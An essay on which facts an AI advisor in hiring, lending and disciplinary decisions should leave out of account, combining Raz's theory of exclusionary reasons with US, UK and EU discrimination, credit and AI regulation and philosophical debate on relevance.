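# Which Considerations an AI Advisor Should Refuse to Weigh in Decisions About People

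## What it means to refuse to weigh a consideration

People who hire staff, lend money or run disciplinary hearings now ask language models (programs that read and write text) for advice on individual cases. They paste in a file and describe the decision. An *AI advisor* is a language model that recommends what to do about a particular person, while a human or an institution makes the decision.

Such files usually hold more than the decision needs. Any fact about the person or the case that might count for or against a decision is a *consideration*, and a consideration is *admissible* if it may count in the decision at hand, whatever its weight. Some considerations catch the eye and yet may have no proper place in the decision. Three cases show the difficulty:

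- A job candidate has a three-year gap in her work history. In her letter she explains that she spent those years caring for her two small children.
- A loan applicant falls just under the lender's minimum credit score. She attaches a letter about losing her home.
- An employee faces dismissal for repeated lateness. During the months in question he was caring for an ill parent.

The law determines part of how an advisor should treat these facts, and moral argument about their relevance has to determine much of the rest. To apply either, we first need to know what an advisor does when it leaves a fact out.

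### Four ways to treat a fact

The advisor might never receive the loan applicant's letter. It might read the letter and give it no weight, or only a little. It might also give the letter full weight and still recommend refusing the loan because other considerations outweigh it.

An example with invented numbers shows the differences. Suppose the lender allows loans below the minimum credit score when the rest of the file is strong enough, and the advisor adds up units for and against the loan. A steady income and low debts count 60 units in favour. The letter adds 50 more at full weight and 10 at little weight. A large shortfall in the credit score counts 120 units against the loan, and a small one counts fewer.

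| Treatment of the letter | Units in favour | Shortfall counts 120 | Shortfall counts 100 | Shortfall counts 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 110 | refuse | approve | approve |
| Little weight | 70 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Read, no weight | 60 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Never seen | 60 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

All four advisors recommend refusal at the largest shortfall, so nobody could tell them apart from that case alone. Their recommendations differ only when the rest of the file changes or the letter is more harrowing. If the letter's force tripled, the full-weight advisor would approve the loan even at the largest shortfall, and the little-weight advisor would go from 70 units to 90. The advisor that gives the letter no weight would stay at 60 however sad the story became.

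The recommendations in the last two rows are identical, but an advisor that has read the letter can also tell the loan officer that it set the letter aside, or mention that the lender runs a hardship scheme. It may also find something in the letter that does bear on credit, such as a missed payment that the bank recorded against the wrong person. An advisor that never received the letter can't be swayed by it, but can't do any of these things either. Removing a document also doesn't always remove the fact it contains. Without the job candidate's letter, the advisor still sees the three-year gap, which is a *proxy*, meaning a fact that carries information about an excluded one, in this case motherhood.

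Refusing to weigh a consideration means giving it no weight in the decision at hand, whether or not the advisor has seen it. An advisor that reports that a candidate's experience matters more than her childcare duties has still weighed those duties, even though it found them less important.

### Raz's exclusionary reasons

The standard philosophical account of such refusals comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). Most reasons count for or against doing something, as rain is a reason to carry an umbrella. Raz calls these first-order reasons. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on another reason. An *exclusionary reason* is a second-order reason not to act on certain other reasons, even if they are good ones.

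Kiesewetter (2024), in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*, quotes Raz's example of a father called Colin. Colin has promised his wife that in decisions about their son's education he will act only for the son's interests. He must decide whether to send the boy to a public school, which in Britain means a fee-paying one. If he does, he cannot give up his job to write the book he longs to write. He is also prominent in his community, so other parents will follow his lead, including some who can hardly afford it. Both are real reasons against the school. The promise bars Colin from acting on them, but it doesn't make them false or weaker, and it doesn't count for or against any particular school. So if the son's interests favour the fee-paying school, Colin should choose it, even if all the reasons taken together favour the state school. Raz writes that in such a case "one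 should act for the weaker rather than the stronger reason".

An exclusionary reason prevails in such a conflict because it is of a higher order, whatever its weight. Moore, a critic who debated the idea with Raz from the 1980s on, writes in *Requiem for a Concept* (2023) that Raz used it to explain promises, oaths, personal decisions, expert advice, military commands, the rulings of judges and umpires, and mandatory rules in general, among other things. Heuer, in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (2023), discusses the role of exclusion in explaining how a duty differs from an ordinary reason.

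An employer's policy of judging candidates on skills and experience alone works like Colin's promise. The promise doesn't favour any school, but it excludes his book from the decision. The policy likewise doesn't favour any candidate, but it excludes an applicant's children from the decision.

The account also explains why someone can regret a correct refusal. Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, describes a judge who must impose a minimum sentence although the case calls for leniency. The judge applies the rule but regrets it, because the grounds for leniency are still good. A loan officer may feel the same about the letter. If the applicant had invented the story, the officer would have no such reason for regret.

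Raz excludes acting on a reason but allows thinking about it. He sees no objection to a person "going through the arguments to amuse himself", so long as he does not act on the result. Whiting, in *Against Second-Order Reasons*, makes the same point with the example of Kelly, a mother who has promised to choose her daughter's school on educational grounds. Kelly may consider what each school would do for her own career and even weigh that against the teaching. Her promise requires only that she not choose the school on that basis.

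This matters because a language model has already read the whole file, including the letter, before it writes the first word of its recommendation. If refusing to weigh a fact meant never entertaining it, the model would already have failed, and the only remedy would be to remove such facts from the file beforehand. On Raz's view, the advisor may summarise the letter or explain why it does not count, provided that the recommendation does not rest on it. His standard is stricter in another respect, because an advisor that never mentions the candidate's children still violates it by marking her down for having them.

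Raz's standard is hard to apply to a machine, though, because it concerns motives. As Kiesewetter observes, one can comply with an exclusionary reason either by not doing the act or by doing it for some other reason. Two advisors might both recommend rejecting the candidate, one because she lacks a required licence and the other because of her children, and only the second violates the standard. Raz's theory does not help determine whether a language model has motives in the sense he needed. A workable substitute is to ask whether the recommendation would change if the fact were absent and everything else stayed the same. But this test can miss a fact that the advisor did weigh. In the column of the table with the largest shortfall, removing the letter does not change the recommendation, even for the advisor that gives the letter full weight.

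### Whether exclusion is only a weight of zero

Many philosophers doubt that excluding a reason is distinct from weighing it. Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, suggests that one important type of exclusion is a special case of reweighting. People who know that their judgment is unreliable may decide to treat a reason as heavier or lighter than it seems to them. Perry calls a reason for doing so a reweighting reason, and an exclusionary reason of this type is then a reason to set the weight at zero.

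Perry limits the claim to strategies for coping with uncertainty about what one ought to do. He does not extend it to what he calls the objective balance of reasons, the result that a fully informed person would reach by faultless reasoning. There, he finds that the idea of reweighting "does not even seem to be coherent". Promises, as Raz analyses them, belong on that objective side, so Perry's reduction does not apply to Colin's case, although Perry also suspects that objective exclusion may not be coherent either.

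The distinction is useful for anyone setting up an advisor. One lender might bar hardship letters because its officers overreact to them. The bar compensates for bad judgment, and the reason for it would no longer apply if the lender found an advisor that read such letters without overreacting. An employer might bar facts about children because it thinks a fair hiring decision should not depend on them. Better judgment would not remove that reason. Adams draws a similar line using another of Raz's examples, Ann, who is offered a complicated investment late at night and declines to assess it because she is exhausted. Her reason for not deciding would no longer apply if she slept or if an alert partner took over the papers.

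Other critics take the point about weight further. Mian (2002), in *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that examples of exclusion in a strong sense are extremely hard to find, and that exclusion in any weaker sense looks the same as weight. Jordan (2018), in *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority*, would give exclusion a much smaller role, if any, and rely on familiar relations such as outweighing. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons.

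The critics have a case about any single recommendation, since an advisor that gives the letter zero weight will recommend the same thing as one that excludes it. But the weight has to be exactly zero. A small weight is a different policy, because a strong enough story can still change the recommendation. The zero also has to apply to one decision only. The applicant's loss of her home should count for nothing in the credit assessment, but for a great deal when someone at the lender decides whether to offer her a debt counsellor. A theory based only on how much a fact weighs doesn't include that restriction, so it has to be added separately.

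Whiting accepts that exclusion, if it existed, would differ from outweighing and from *undercutting*, in which a further fact reduces or removes a reason's force. For example, if Kelly has promised to meet Dave at the pub and Dave releases her, the promise no longer gives her any reason to go. His own objection is that nobody can act on a second-order reason. He holds that a fact is a reason for you to do something only if you could do it for that reason. Kelly can choose a school because of its teaching. But if her promise about that choice were a second-order reason, she would have to be able to choose the school because of its teaching *because* she promised to. Whiting thinks this is impossible, since one cannot do something for a reason for a reason.

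He supports this by arguing that people who do the right thing for a good reason deserve some credit for it. If Kelly cares about her daughter's education solely because she promised Dave that she would decide on that ground, and would otherwise have picked the school that suited her career, it seems wrong to praise her for picking the better school. Whiting concludes that she was not acting for the sake of the education. He adds that second-order reasons resemble reasons "of the wrong kind", such as a billionaire's offer of a reward for *intending* to drink a toxin, which does not make drinking it a good idea.

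In reply, *Responding to second‐order reasons* (Keeling, 2023) defends the existence of second-order reasons by explaining what it would be to respond to one. The dispute matters less for an AI advisor than one might expect, because Whiting agrees that Kelly can put her career out of mind for a reason. He describes her promise as an ordinary reason to direct her attention one way rather than another. On that description, an instruction to leave the candidate's children out of account still makes sense as an instruction about how to deliberate, but Raz's permission to think about an excluded fact would then need some other support.

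### Adams's defence, and when an excluded fact may return

Adams thinks that the objections about motive succeed against Raz, so he rebuilds exclusion without relying on motive. He argues that a promise to fetch someone from the airport concerns what one is to do and has little to do with the feelings one does it from. On his account, an exclusionary reason disqualifies another reason from *justifying* a particular kind of choice. His model is the rule in American criminal trials that keeps out evidence obtained in violation of the defendant's rights. A confession that the police extracted illegally may be perfectly reliable, but the court still removes it because a verdict is also an exercise of state power and has to be fair as well as accurate. The court would not need this rule for a confession the police had faked, because a fake proves nothing. In Adams's terms, a fact is undercut when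 it is itself flawed, and excluded when a feature of the choice disqualifies it.

On this view, some values partly consist in excluding certain considerations. Fair hiring for public posts must exclude religion, and fair grading must exclude how much the teacher likes the student. Liking the student more does not justify changing the grade even slightly. The clearest practical sign that a consideration is excluded is that strengthening it does not change the decision. So if an advisor would give a better recommendation because a letter was more moving, it is already weighing how moving the letter is.

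One objection is that institutions cannot strip suffering of its moral force by adopting a rule. As Moore put it in an earlier exchange with Raz, "We do not have anything like this kind of sovereignty over morality." Adams answers that exclusion is narrow. Suppose a driver sees an injured animal beside a motorway where stopping is illegal. The law disqualifies the animal's pain as a ground for lawfully pulling over, but the pain is still a reason to call animal control or to leave at the next exit and come back. Kiesewetter classes this as a theory on which exclusion cancels reasons. Adams denies that it is one. If the law cancelled the pain as a reason, the driver could not act on it in these other ways either. The same applies to the loan applicant's letter. If she writes that she is sleeping in her car, the advisor can tell the officer and suggest emergency housing help, but her situation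 still adds nothing to the credit assessment.

Philosophers disagree about whether an excluded fact can ever come back into the decision itself. Raz held that an exclusionary reason always prevails over the reasons it excludes. *Authority, Excluded Reasons and Moral Conflict* argues that excluded reasons can defeat the exclusion if they are weighty enough. Adams also lets them return, but on stricter terms. A soldier under orders normally leaves the balancing of military aims against civilian deaths to others, but must refuse to commit an atrocity. The excluded reason must be strong enough to outweigh the reasons for making this choice as a soldier at all, which takes far more than tipping the ordinary balance, and the soldier does not reopen the question with every order.

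That model seems right for an advisor, with one addition. The advisor does not make the decision, so it has no authority to suspend the lender's or the employer's rules by itself. When a case looks extreme enough to justify an exception, the advisor should tell the human so openly and keep the excluded fact out of its ordinary recommendation.

### Two errors

In each of the three cases, an advisor can wrongly count a consideration or wrongly exclude one.

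Counting a consideration that should be excluded may hurt or help the job candidate. An advisor might mark her down because it predicts that a mother of small children will often be absent, or mark her up because it judges her admirable. But if it ignores her whole letter, it may also miss the bookkeeping course she mentions finishing during those years, which is a qualification like any other.

The loan applicant's letter about losing her home may be a *sympathy cue*, content that arouses pity or warmth without bearing on the stated criteria. In that case, an advisor that relaxes the minimum score because of the letter has made the error of counting it. But if the lender's policy makes an exception for people whose score fell because of a single event that is now over, the letter contains evidence the advisor needs.

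The employee's case shows most clearly how correcting one error can cause the other. Many employers would not want pity to decide who keeps a job, and a manager might sensibly tell the advisor to ignore personal circumstances. But if the firm's disciplinary rules provide for a warning instead of dismissal when an employee has been caring for a sick relative, the parent's illness is *mitigation*, a circumstance that the rules recognise as a ground for a milder outcome. An advisor that follows the manager's instruction will then recommend dismissal against the firm's own rules. Its recommendation will probably discuss only dates and minutes late, so neither the manager nor the employee will be able to see that anything is missing.

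## Checking what the law forbids, permits and requires

The law forbids certain uses of some facts in a person's file, requires the decision-maker to consider others, and leaves the decision-maker to judge whether the rest are relevant. Anyone setting up an AI advisor has to find out which facts fall into each group for the country, state and kind of decision involved, because the rules vary more than one might expect.

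### Must, may and must not

Judges who review government decisions sort considerations into three classes: those the decision-maker must take into account, those it may take into account, and those it must ignore. The usual source is Robin Cooke's judgment in the New Zealand Court of Appeal in *CREEDNZ Inc v The Governor General* (1981), a failed challenge to the fast-tracking of an aluminium smelter. Cooke held that a court can strike down a decision for overlooking something only if the statute, expressly or by implication, required the decision-maker to consider it. A court cannot do so merely because the point was a proper one to consider, or even because the judges would have considered it themselves. But he accepted that some matters are "so obviously material" to a particular decision that a court will read a duty to consider them into the statute.

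A decision-maker may therefore have to consider things that no statute lists. Crown Law's *Q15*, a guide by New Zealand's government lawyers, cites the case of a prisoner named Taylor. The authorities had refused to let journalists interview him, and he won because the authorities had an implied duty to consider his freedom of expression. Where the law permits a consideration but does not require it, the guide leaves officials to decide whether it is relevant and how much weight to give it, as long as a reasonable person could have taken the same approach.

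In the Australian case *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a minister had to decide whether to grant land to Aboriginal claimants. A mining company had written to his predecessors that the official report on the claim understated what the company stood to lose, but his department left this out of its brief, so he never knew about it. The High Court still held that he had failed to consider something the statute obliged him to consider. An AI advisor can cause the same error if it leaves such a fact out when it summarizes a file for a manager.

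The law sometimes requires a decision-maker to ignore facts that are true and powerful. In 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reviewed the minimum term that the Home Secretary had set for Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, who had killed a two-year-old when they were ten. He had taken account of a petition with some 278,000 signatures and more than 20,000 coupons cut from a newspaper. Most of the judges held that he should have ignored the campaign. He was doing a judge's job when he set the term, and a judge may not increase a sentence because the public demands it.

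The law rules out other facts because they are absurd grounds for a decision. In *Short v Poole Corporation* (1926), Lord Justice Warrington imagined an education authority that dismissed a teacher for having red hair, and thought that a court would set the dismissal aside. Mrs Short herself had lost her post because she was married, and the court upheld her dismissal. British law now protects employees from discrimination for being married, so an employer can no longer count that fact against them.

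These doctrines bind public bodies, but private employers and lenders have far more freedom. In most US states a private school could still dismiss a teacher for having red hair, because employers can usually dismiss people for any reason that no statute prohibits. Discrimination law and consumer law set most of the rules about what private decision-makers must consider or ignore.

### Hiring: treatment and impact

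In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal statutes add disability and being aged 40 or over. Each of these is a *protected characteristic*, a trait that the law forbids or restricts as a basis for decisions.

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A manager commits it if he marks a mother down for having small children but would not do the same to a father. This is true even if he likes her, because acting on a stereotype is enough. He also commits it if he gives a mother extra credit for raising children but gives a father none. Title VII protects men too, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court confirmed that members of a majority group face no higher burden of proof.

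*Disparate impact* can arise without such a motive, when a practice that looks neutral excludes members of one group much more often than others. The applicant must identify the practice and show the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less disparity.

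Suppose an advisor recommends rejecting everyone with a career gap of more than a year. If 30 per cent of the women in the pool and 10 per cent of the men have such a gap, 70 per cent of the women and 90 per cent of the men get through. The ratio of those two rates is 0.78, and under federal guidelines adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 counted as a sign of adverse impact. The employer would have to show that a gap predicts something the job requires.

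The leading American case on parents is *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1971. Ida Phillips wanted a job as an assembly trainee, but the company told her it was not accepting applications from women with pre-school-age children, although it employed men who had them. In its defence, the company pointed out that women made up 70 to 75 per cent of the applicants for the job and 75 to 80 per cent of those it hired. The appeals court accepted this defence. A brief in the case, LDF Recollection's *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corporation Brief Amicus Curiae*, quotes the court's view that the company had applied a "two-pronged qualification" and had not discriminated against women as a whole. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Title VII did not permit "one hiring policy for women and another for men" when both had small children.

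Overall hiring rates are a poor check on an advisor, as the company's figures show. If 145 of 200 applicants and 31 of the 40 people hired were women, which fits the percentages in the record, the company would have hired 21 per cent of the women and 16 per cent of the men. A comparison by sex alone would suggest that it favoured women. Someone would see the rule only by comparing mothers with fathers.

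The Court sent the case back for more evidence, so Phillips did not win outright. The Court suggested that the company might still justify its policy if family obligations were "demonstrably more relevant to job performance for a woman than for a man". Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that this would let employers rely on old stereotypes again. He thought an employer could hold everyone to the same performance standards and require both mothers and fathers to arrange childcare so that their work did not suffer.

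Marshall's remark also shows the limit of the protection. Title VII requires an employer to treat mothers and fathers alike, and an employer that turned away every parent of small children would be doing so. It would probably still face a disparate-impact claim if the rule excluded more women than men.

Some places protect parenthood itself. Alaska's employment law covers parenthood, New York State's covers familial status, and New York City's covers people who care for a child or a disabled relative. Australia's Fair Work Act covers family or carer's responsibilities. US federal law has no equivalent for private-sector jobs.

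The UK's Equality Act 2010 does not list being a parent among its nine protected characteristics either, though it does list sex, marriage, and pregnancy and maternity. A British mother therefore has to argue, as Phillips did, that the employer would have treated a father better, or claim *indirect discrimination*, which resembles disparate impact. For an indirect claim, she must show that a neutral rule puts women at a particular disadvantage, and the employer must then show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Dobson v North Cumbria Integrated Care*, a 2021 case about a community nurse who could not work flexible weekends, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that tribunals should accept without fresh proof that women carry more of the burden of childcare. That makes such claims easier to start, though the employer may still justify its rule.

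So an employer that counts the job candidate's children against her, but would not count a father's against him, is breaking the law in both countries unless a narrow exception applies. If it counts children against parents of either sex, whether it is breaking the law depends on where the employer is and whether it can justify the effect on women. Both countries' laws allow the advisor to count her bookkeeping course.

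Employment law also requires employers to consider some personal information. Before rejecting a qualified person because of a limitation caused by a disability, an employer generally has to ask whether a reasonable accommodation would remove the problem. An advisor told to disregard all health information can't help answer that question. Under the US Family and Medical Leave Act, eligible employees can take leave, sometimes a few hours at a time, to care for a parent with a serious health condition. The employer must not count that leave against them under an attendance policy. If the employee who was late while caring for his parent was taking protected leave, the advisor must disregard his lateness, and it needs to know about the parent's illness to recognize this.

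### Lending: one fact by two routes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits US lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. Its general rule, in section 1002.6, lets a lender consider any information it obtains, as long as the lender does not use it to discriminate on a prohibited ground. Other provisions restrict particular uses of information.

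Under section 1002.5, a lender may ask how many dependants an applicant has, how old they are and what they cost, as long as it asks regardless of sex, marital status or any other prohibited ground. It may not ask about birth control, the ability to have children or plans to have them. Section 1002.6 forbids the lender to assume, or infer from aggregate statistics, that any category of people is likely to have or raise children and lose income as a result. This ban applies even if the statistics are accurate and might well improve the lender's predictions. The lender may still consider how large an applicant's actual income is and whether it will probably continue.

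Suppose the loan applicant's letter also mentions two small children, and that she earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,100 towards debts and $900 for childcare. Leaving aside her credit score for now, suppose the lender wants applicants to have at least $1,500 left each month.

| What the advisor does with the children | Income counted | Left each month | Affordability test | Under Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
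| Ignores them | $4,000 | $2,900 | passes | permitted |
| Subtracts the actual childcare cost | $4,000 | $2,000 | passes | permitted, if it does the same for fathers |
| Subtracts the cost, and assumes that mothers cut their hours by a fifth | $3,200 | $1,200 | fails | prohibited |
| Subtracts the cost, and uses a one-fifth cut in hours that she has reported | $3,200 | $1,200 | fails | permitted, if it does the same for fathers |

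An advisor that assumes a cut in hours and one that reads about a real cut arrive at the same $1,200 and the same refusal. They differ in whether the $800 reduction rests on an assumption or on evidence in the file. Deleting the children and their costs from the file would change both results, so that test alone could not separate lawful advice from unlawful advice. A blanket instruction to ignore children would prevent the unlawful assumption, but would also overstate what this applicant can afford by $900 a month.

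Regulation B doesn't prohibit a lender from considering the loss of her home either, and one provision may require it to. A lender that uses credit history must also consider, at the applicant's request, information she presents that tends to show the history doesn't accurately reflect her creditworthiness. She may explain in her letter that her score fell because of a single event that is now over, and ask the lender to take this into account. If the lender has told its advisor to skip personal letters, it will probably miss information it has a duty to consider. The lender doesn't have to find her explanation convincing or make the loan. Nor does this provision require it to consider her description of how frightened she was.

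Which characteristics are protected also depends on the type of loan. The Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, protects pregnant women and families with children under 18. For car loans, federal law doesn't list being a parent as a protected characteristic.

### The rules in late 2026

US federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed them to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical analysis from a consumer-law organisation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, then issued a final rule on April 22, 2026 that removes the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact, and states that ECOA does not recognise such liability. The rule takes effect on July 21, 2026,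 according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), which also describes two other major changes, to the rules on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programmes. None of these three changes alters the provisions on dependants and childbearing.

The CFPB now concentrates on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports. An advisor that scores every applicant by the same neutral rule is therefore unlikely to face action from the Bureau, even if the rule excludes far more women than men. A lender should be slow to rely on this, because courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the statute, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final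 Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that the change does not alter the Fair Housing Act or state laws, so it mainly affects credit cards, car finance and personal loans.

The executive order changed what the federal government enforces in hiring, but it could not repeal Title VII, and applicants can still sue. In the most closely watched suit, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that companies using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 positions. In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim of age discrimination. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, but she dismissed a cancer survivor's disability claim because the complaint did not describe how the software had disadvantaged her or anyone else with a physical disability.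 HR Dive (2026) reports that the plaintiffs responded by alleging that the tools used interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns typical of treatment and recovery.

On June 22 Judge Lin refused to dismiss the allegation that Workday's software screens out applicants through "proxy indicators" of illness and disability such as employment gaps, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She has not found that it does, and Workday denies it, saying its technology uses only qualifications and not protected traits. But an employment gap can easily be mistaken for a fact about qualifications. Someone who buys or builds an advisor should ask how it treats employment gaps as well as whether it receives health data.

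Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect, after a developer sued and the federal government joined the challenge. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. The new law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027 about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits.

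The Colorado law covers a tool if its output is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The statute expressly includes recommendations, so it can cover an AI advisor even though a human decides. It does not cover a tool that only summarises a file for human review. It also exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy prohibits them. An employer that writes standing instructions for screening candidates has probably configured the chatbot for a covered decision and lost that exemption.

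The Colorado law requires employers and lenders to tell people that they use such a tool and to keep records for at least three years. After an adverse outcome, they must explain the tool's role to the person and offer a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and may not simply default to the tool's output. The statute relies on existing discrimination law instead of listing facts to ignore, and using an automated tool is no defence.

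The attorney general, who alone enforces these duties, must issue detailed rules by January 1. The rules were still in draft at the public hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for that hearing, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses would get no binding grace period, only a statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

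California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day but often will not cover an AI advisor. They apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026). They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. A manager who approves every recommendation without reading it does not meet that test.

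California's employment regulations on automated systems, in force since October 2025, cover even systems that only help a human decide. They define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. In a discrimination case, evidence that the employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant to its defence, so employers have a legal reason to test before anyone complains.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate job candidates, inform decisions about promotion or dismissal, or assess a person's creditworthiness. The resulting duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new date for hiring and credit systems is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Organisations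 that use these systems will then have to assign competent people to oversee them and, where they control the input, ensure that it is relevant to the system's purpose. This comes close to a legal rule about which information a system may consider, though the Act does not define relevance. The delay doesn't affect European equality law, which already applies to these decisions.

### What the law leaves undecided

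Discrimination and credit law allow a decision-maker to weigh or ignore much of what the three files contain, and give no guidance on which to do. An American firm making unsecured loans may consider an applicant's hardship, and may also ignore it except where the narrow duty about credit history applies. In many states, a private employer may count having small children against mothers and fathers equally, or adopt a policy of never doing so. Even when the law requires a decision-maker to consider something, it rarely specifies how much weight to give it.

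The law mostly neither forbids nor requires weighing sympathy cues. A discrimination claim depends on a comparison between people who differ in a protected characteristic. Suppose two applicants of the same sex, race and age have identical finances, and an advisor recommends the one who wrote a moving letter and rejects the one who didn't write. Neither has an obvious claim under ECOA. They might have one if the effect tracked a protected characteristic, for instance if the advisor responded more favorably to letters from women or to letters in fluent English. Otherwise, any objection has to be based on the lender's own standards of fairness.

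It is also unclear how the legal tests apply to a language model. Disparate treatment depends on why someone acted, and a model's stated reason for its advice may have little to do with how it produced that advice. Judge Lin's rulings so far concern which claims can go forward, so they don't settle what would prove that software rejected a person because of a disability. An employer can't wait for that answer before choosing the model's instructions, and it will have to decide for itself whether most of the facts in its files about people are relevant to the job.

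## Judging relevance where the law leaves room

After applying the legal rules, an employer or lender still has many facts that it may count or ignore. The usual way to sort them is the *purpose test*, which treats a fact as relevant if it bears on what the job, the loan or any other good is for. A firm hires a bookkeeper to keep its accounts, so a candidate's training counts and her taste in music doesn't.

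The test settles many cases quickly, but it is harder to apply when people disagree about the decision's purpose. Its result is also uncomfortable when a fact that seems wrong to use does predict the outcome.

### What the job or the loan is for

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the idea its best-known form in "The Idea of Equality", a 1962 essay reprinted in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He began with the principle that anyone who treats two people differently must give a reason. This rules out very little by itself, since an employer could give "she is a woman" as the reason. Williams therefore added that the reason must be relevant to the good being distributed and must actually determine who receives it. His main example is medical care, which he thinks should be distributed according to illness. Where treatment costs money, two people with the same illness get different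 care because one is rich, which Williams calls "an irrational state of affairs".

University places and jobs usually go by merit instead of need, and Williams thinks relevance is more open to dispute in these cases. A critic of a fee-paying school that gives a superior education might say that its places should go to the most promising children. A defender might reply that the school exists to maintain a tradition of leadership, and that the children of former pupils will do this best. Williams points out that they disagree about what the education is for. But he thinks education can rationally serve only a limited number of purposes, which limits what can count as relevant.

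The candidate's bookkeeping course is plainly relevant to a bookkeeping job. The relevance of the loan applicant's distress at losing her home is less clear, because it depends on the lender's purpose. It doesn't matter to a commercial lender that wants only to be repaid, but a credit union whose members founded it to help one another through hard times might treat the loss as a reason to lend.

Williams gives his own example of a fact that counts for one purpose and not for another. A man spends his life trying to build a machine that could never work. Someone compiling a catalogue of technical achievements has to leave him out, but his years of effort matter to anyone who considers him as a person.

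Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that an activity's purpose doesn't settle what anybody owes. If medical care should go to those with medical needs, he argued, then haircuts should presumably go to those who need haircuts. Yet a barber may choose to serve customers who tip well or whom he likes talking to, and Nozick saw no reason why the purpose of barbering should override the barber's own purposes. If someone insists that doctoring by definition aims at healing, a doctor can say that he practises "schmoctoring", which is the same activity except that it aims to earn him money. Nozick concluded that Williams had simply assumed that society must provide for its members' important needs.

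Pomona College's *Williams on Equality*, a set of lecture notes, suggests that Williams and Nozick were talking past each other. Williams asked how a society could distribute a good rationally, and never claimed that a particular doctor or barber had a duty to provide it. But the notes concede to Nozick that someone should explain why health care is a social responsibility and finding a spouse is not. Russell (1987), in *Nozick, Need and Charity*, answers Nozick by distinguishing goods in general from goods that people essentially need, and defends distributing some goods by need.

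Nozick's objection is strong for private employers. A shopkeeper who gives the Saturday job to a niece has probably wronged nobody. The objection is much weaker once an employer advertises a post with stated criteria. Applicants spend time applying because they trust the advertisement, and an employer that secretly uses other criteria has misled them, even if it never owed anyone a competition. Firms mostly use AI advisors for advertised posts, so an advisor should keep to the stated purpose even if Nozick is right that a barber may choose customers for his own reasons.

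In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer tried to explain where purposes come from. He argued that each kind of good has a meaning shared by the members of a society, and that this meaning determines how it should be distributed. Medical care should be distributed by need, punishment by desert, and higher education by talent. Success in one sphere should not bring advantages in another, as it does when rich people buy political office. On this view, the loan applicant's misfortune gives her a claim to welfare but not to credit. T. M. Scanlon's review "Local Justice", in the *London Review of Books*, summarizes Walzer's thesis as the claim that a society's own meanings are the only standard for judging whether it distributes its goods justly.

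Ronald Dworkin, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in April 1983, replied that Americans share no such meanings on the questions that divide them. They pay for some medical care out of taxes and leave much of the rest to the market. He also noted that many people reject the idea that a fixed set of qualities entitles someone to a place at medical school, regardless of what kind of doctors the society needs. Walzer answered in the same publication that July that people can disagree while interpreting the same tradition. He wrote that selection committees have leeway, but not an infinite amount, because both sides of the argument connect offices at least loosely with talent and performance. Dworkin still maintained that "the tradition runs out where the dispute begins".

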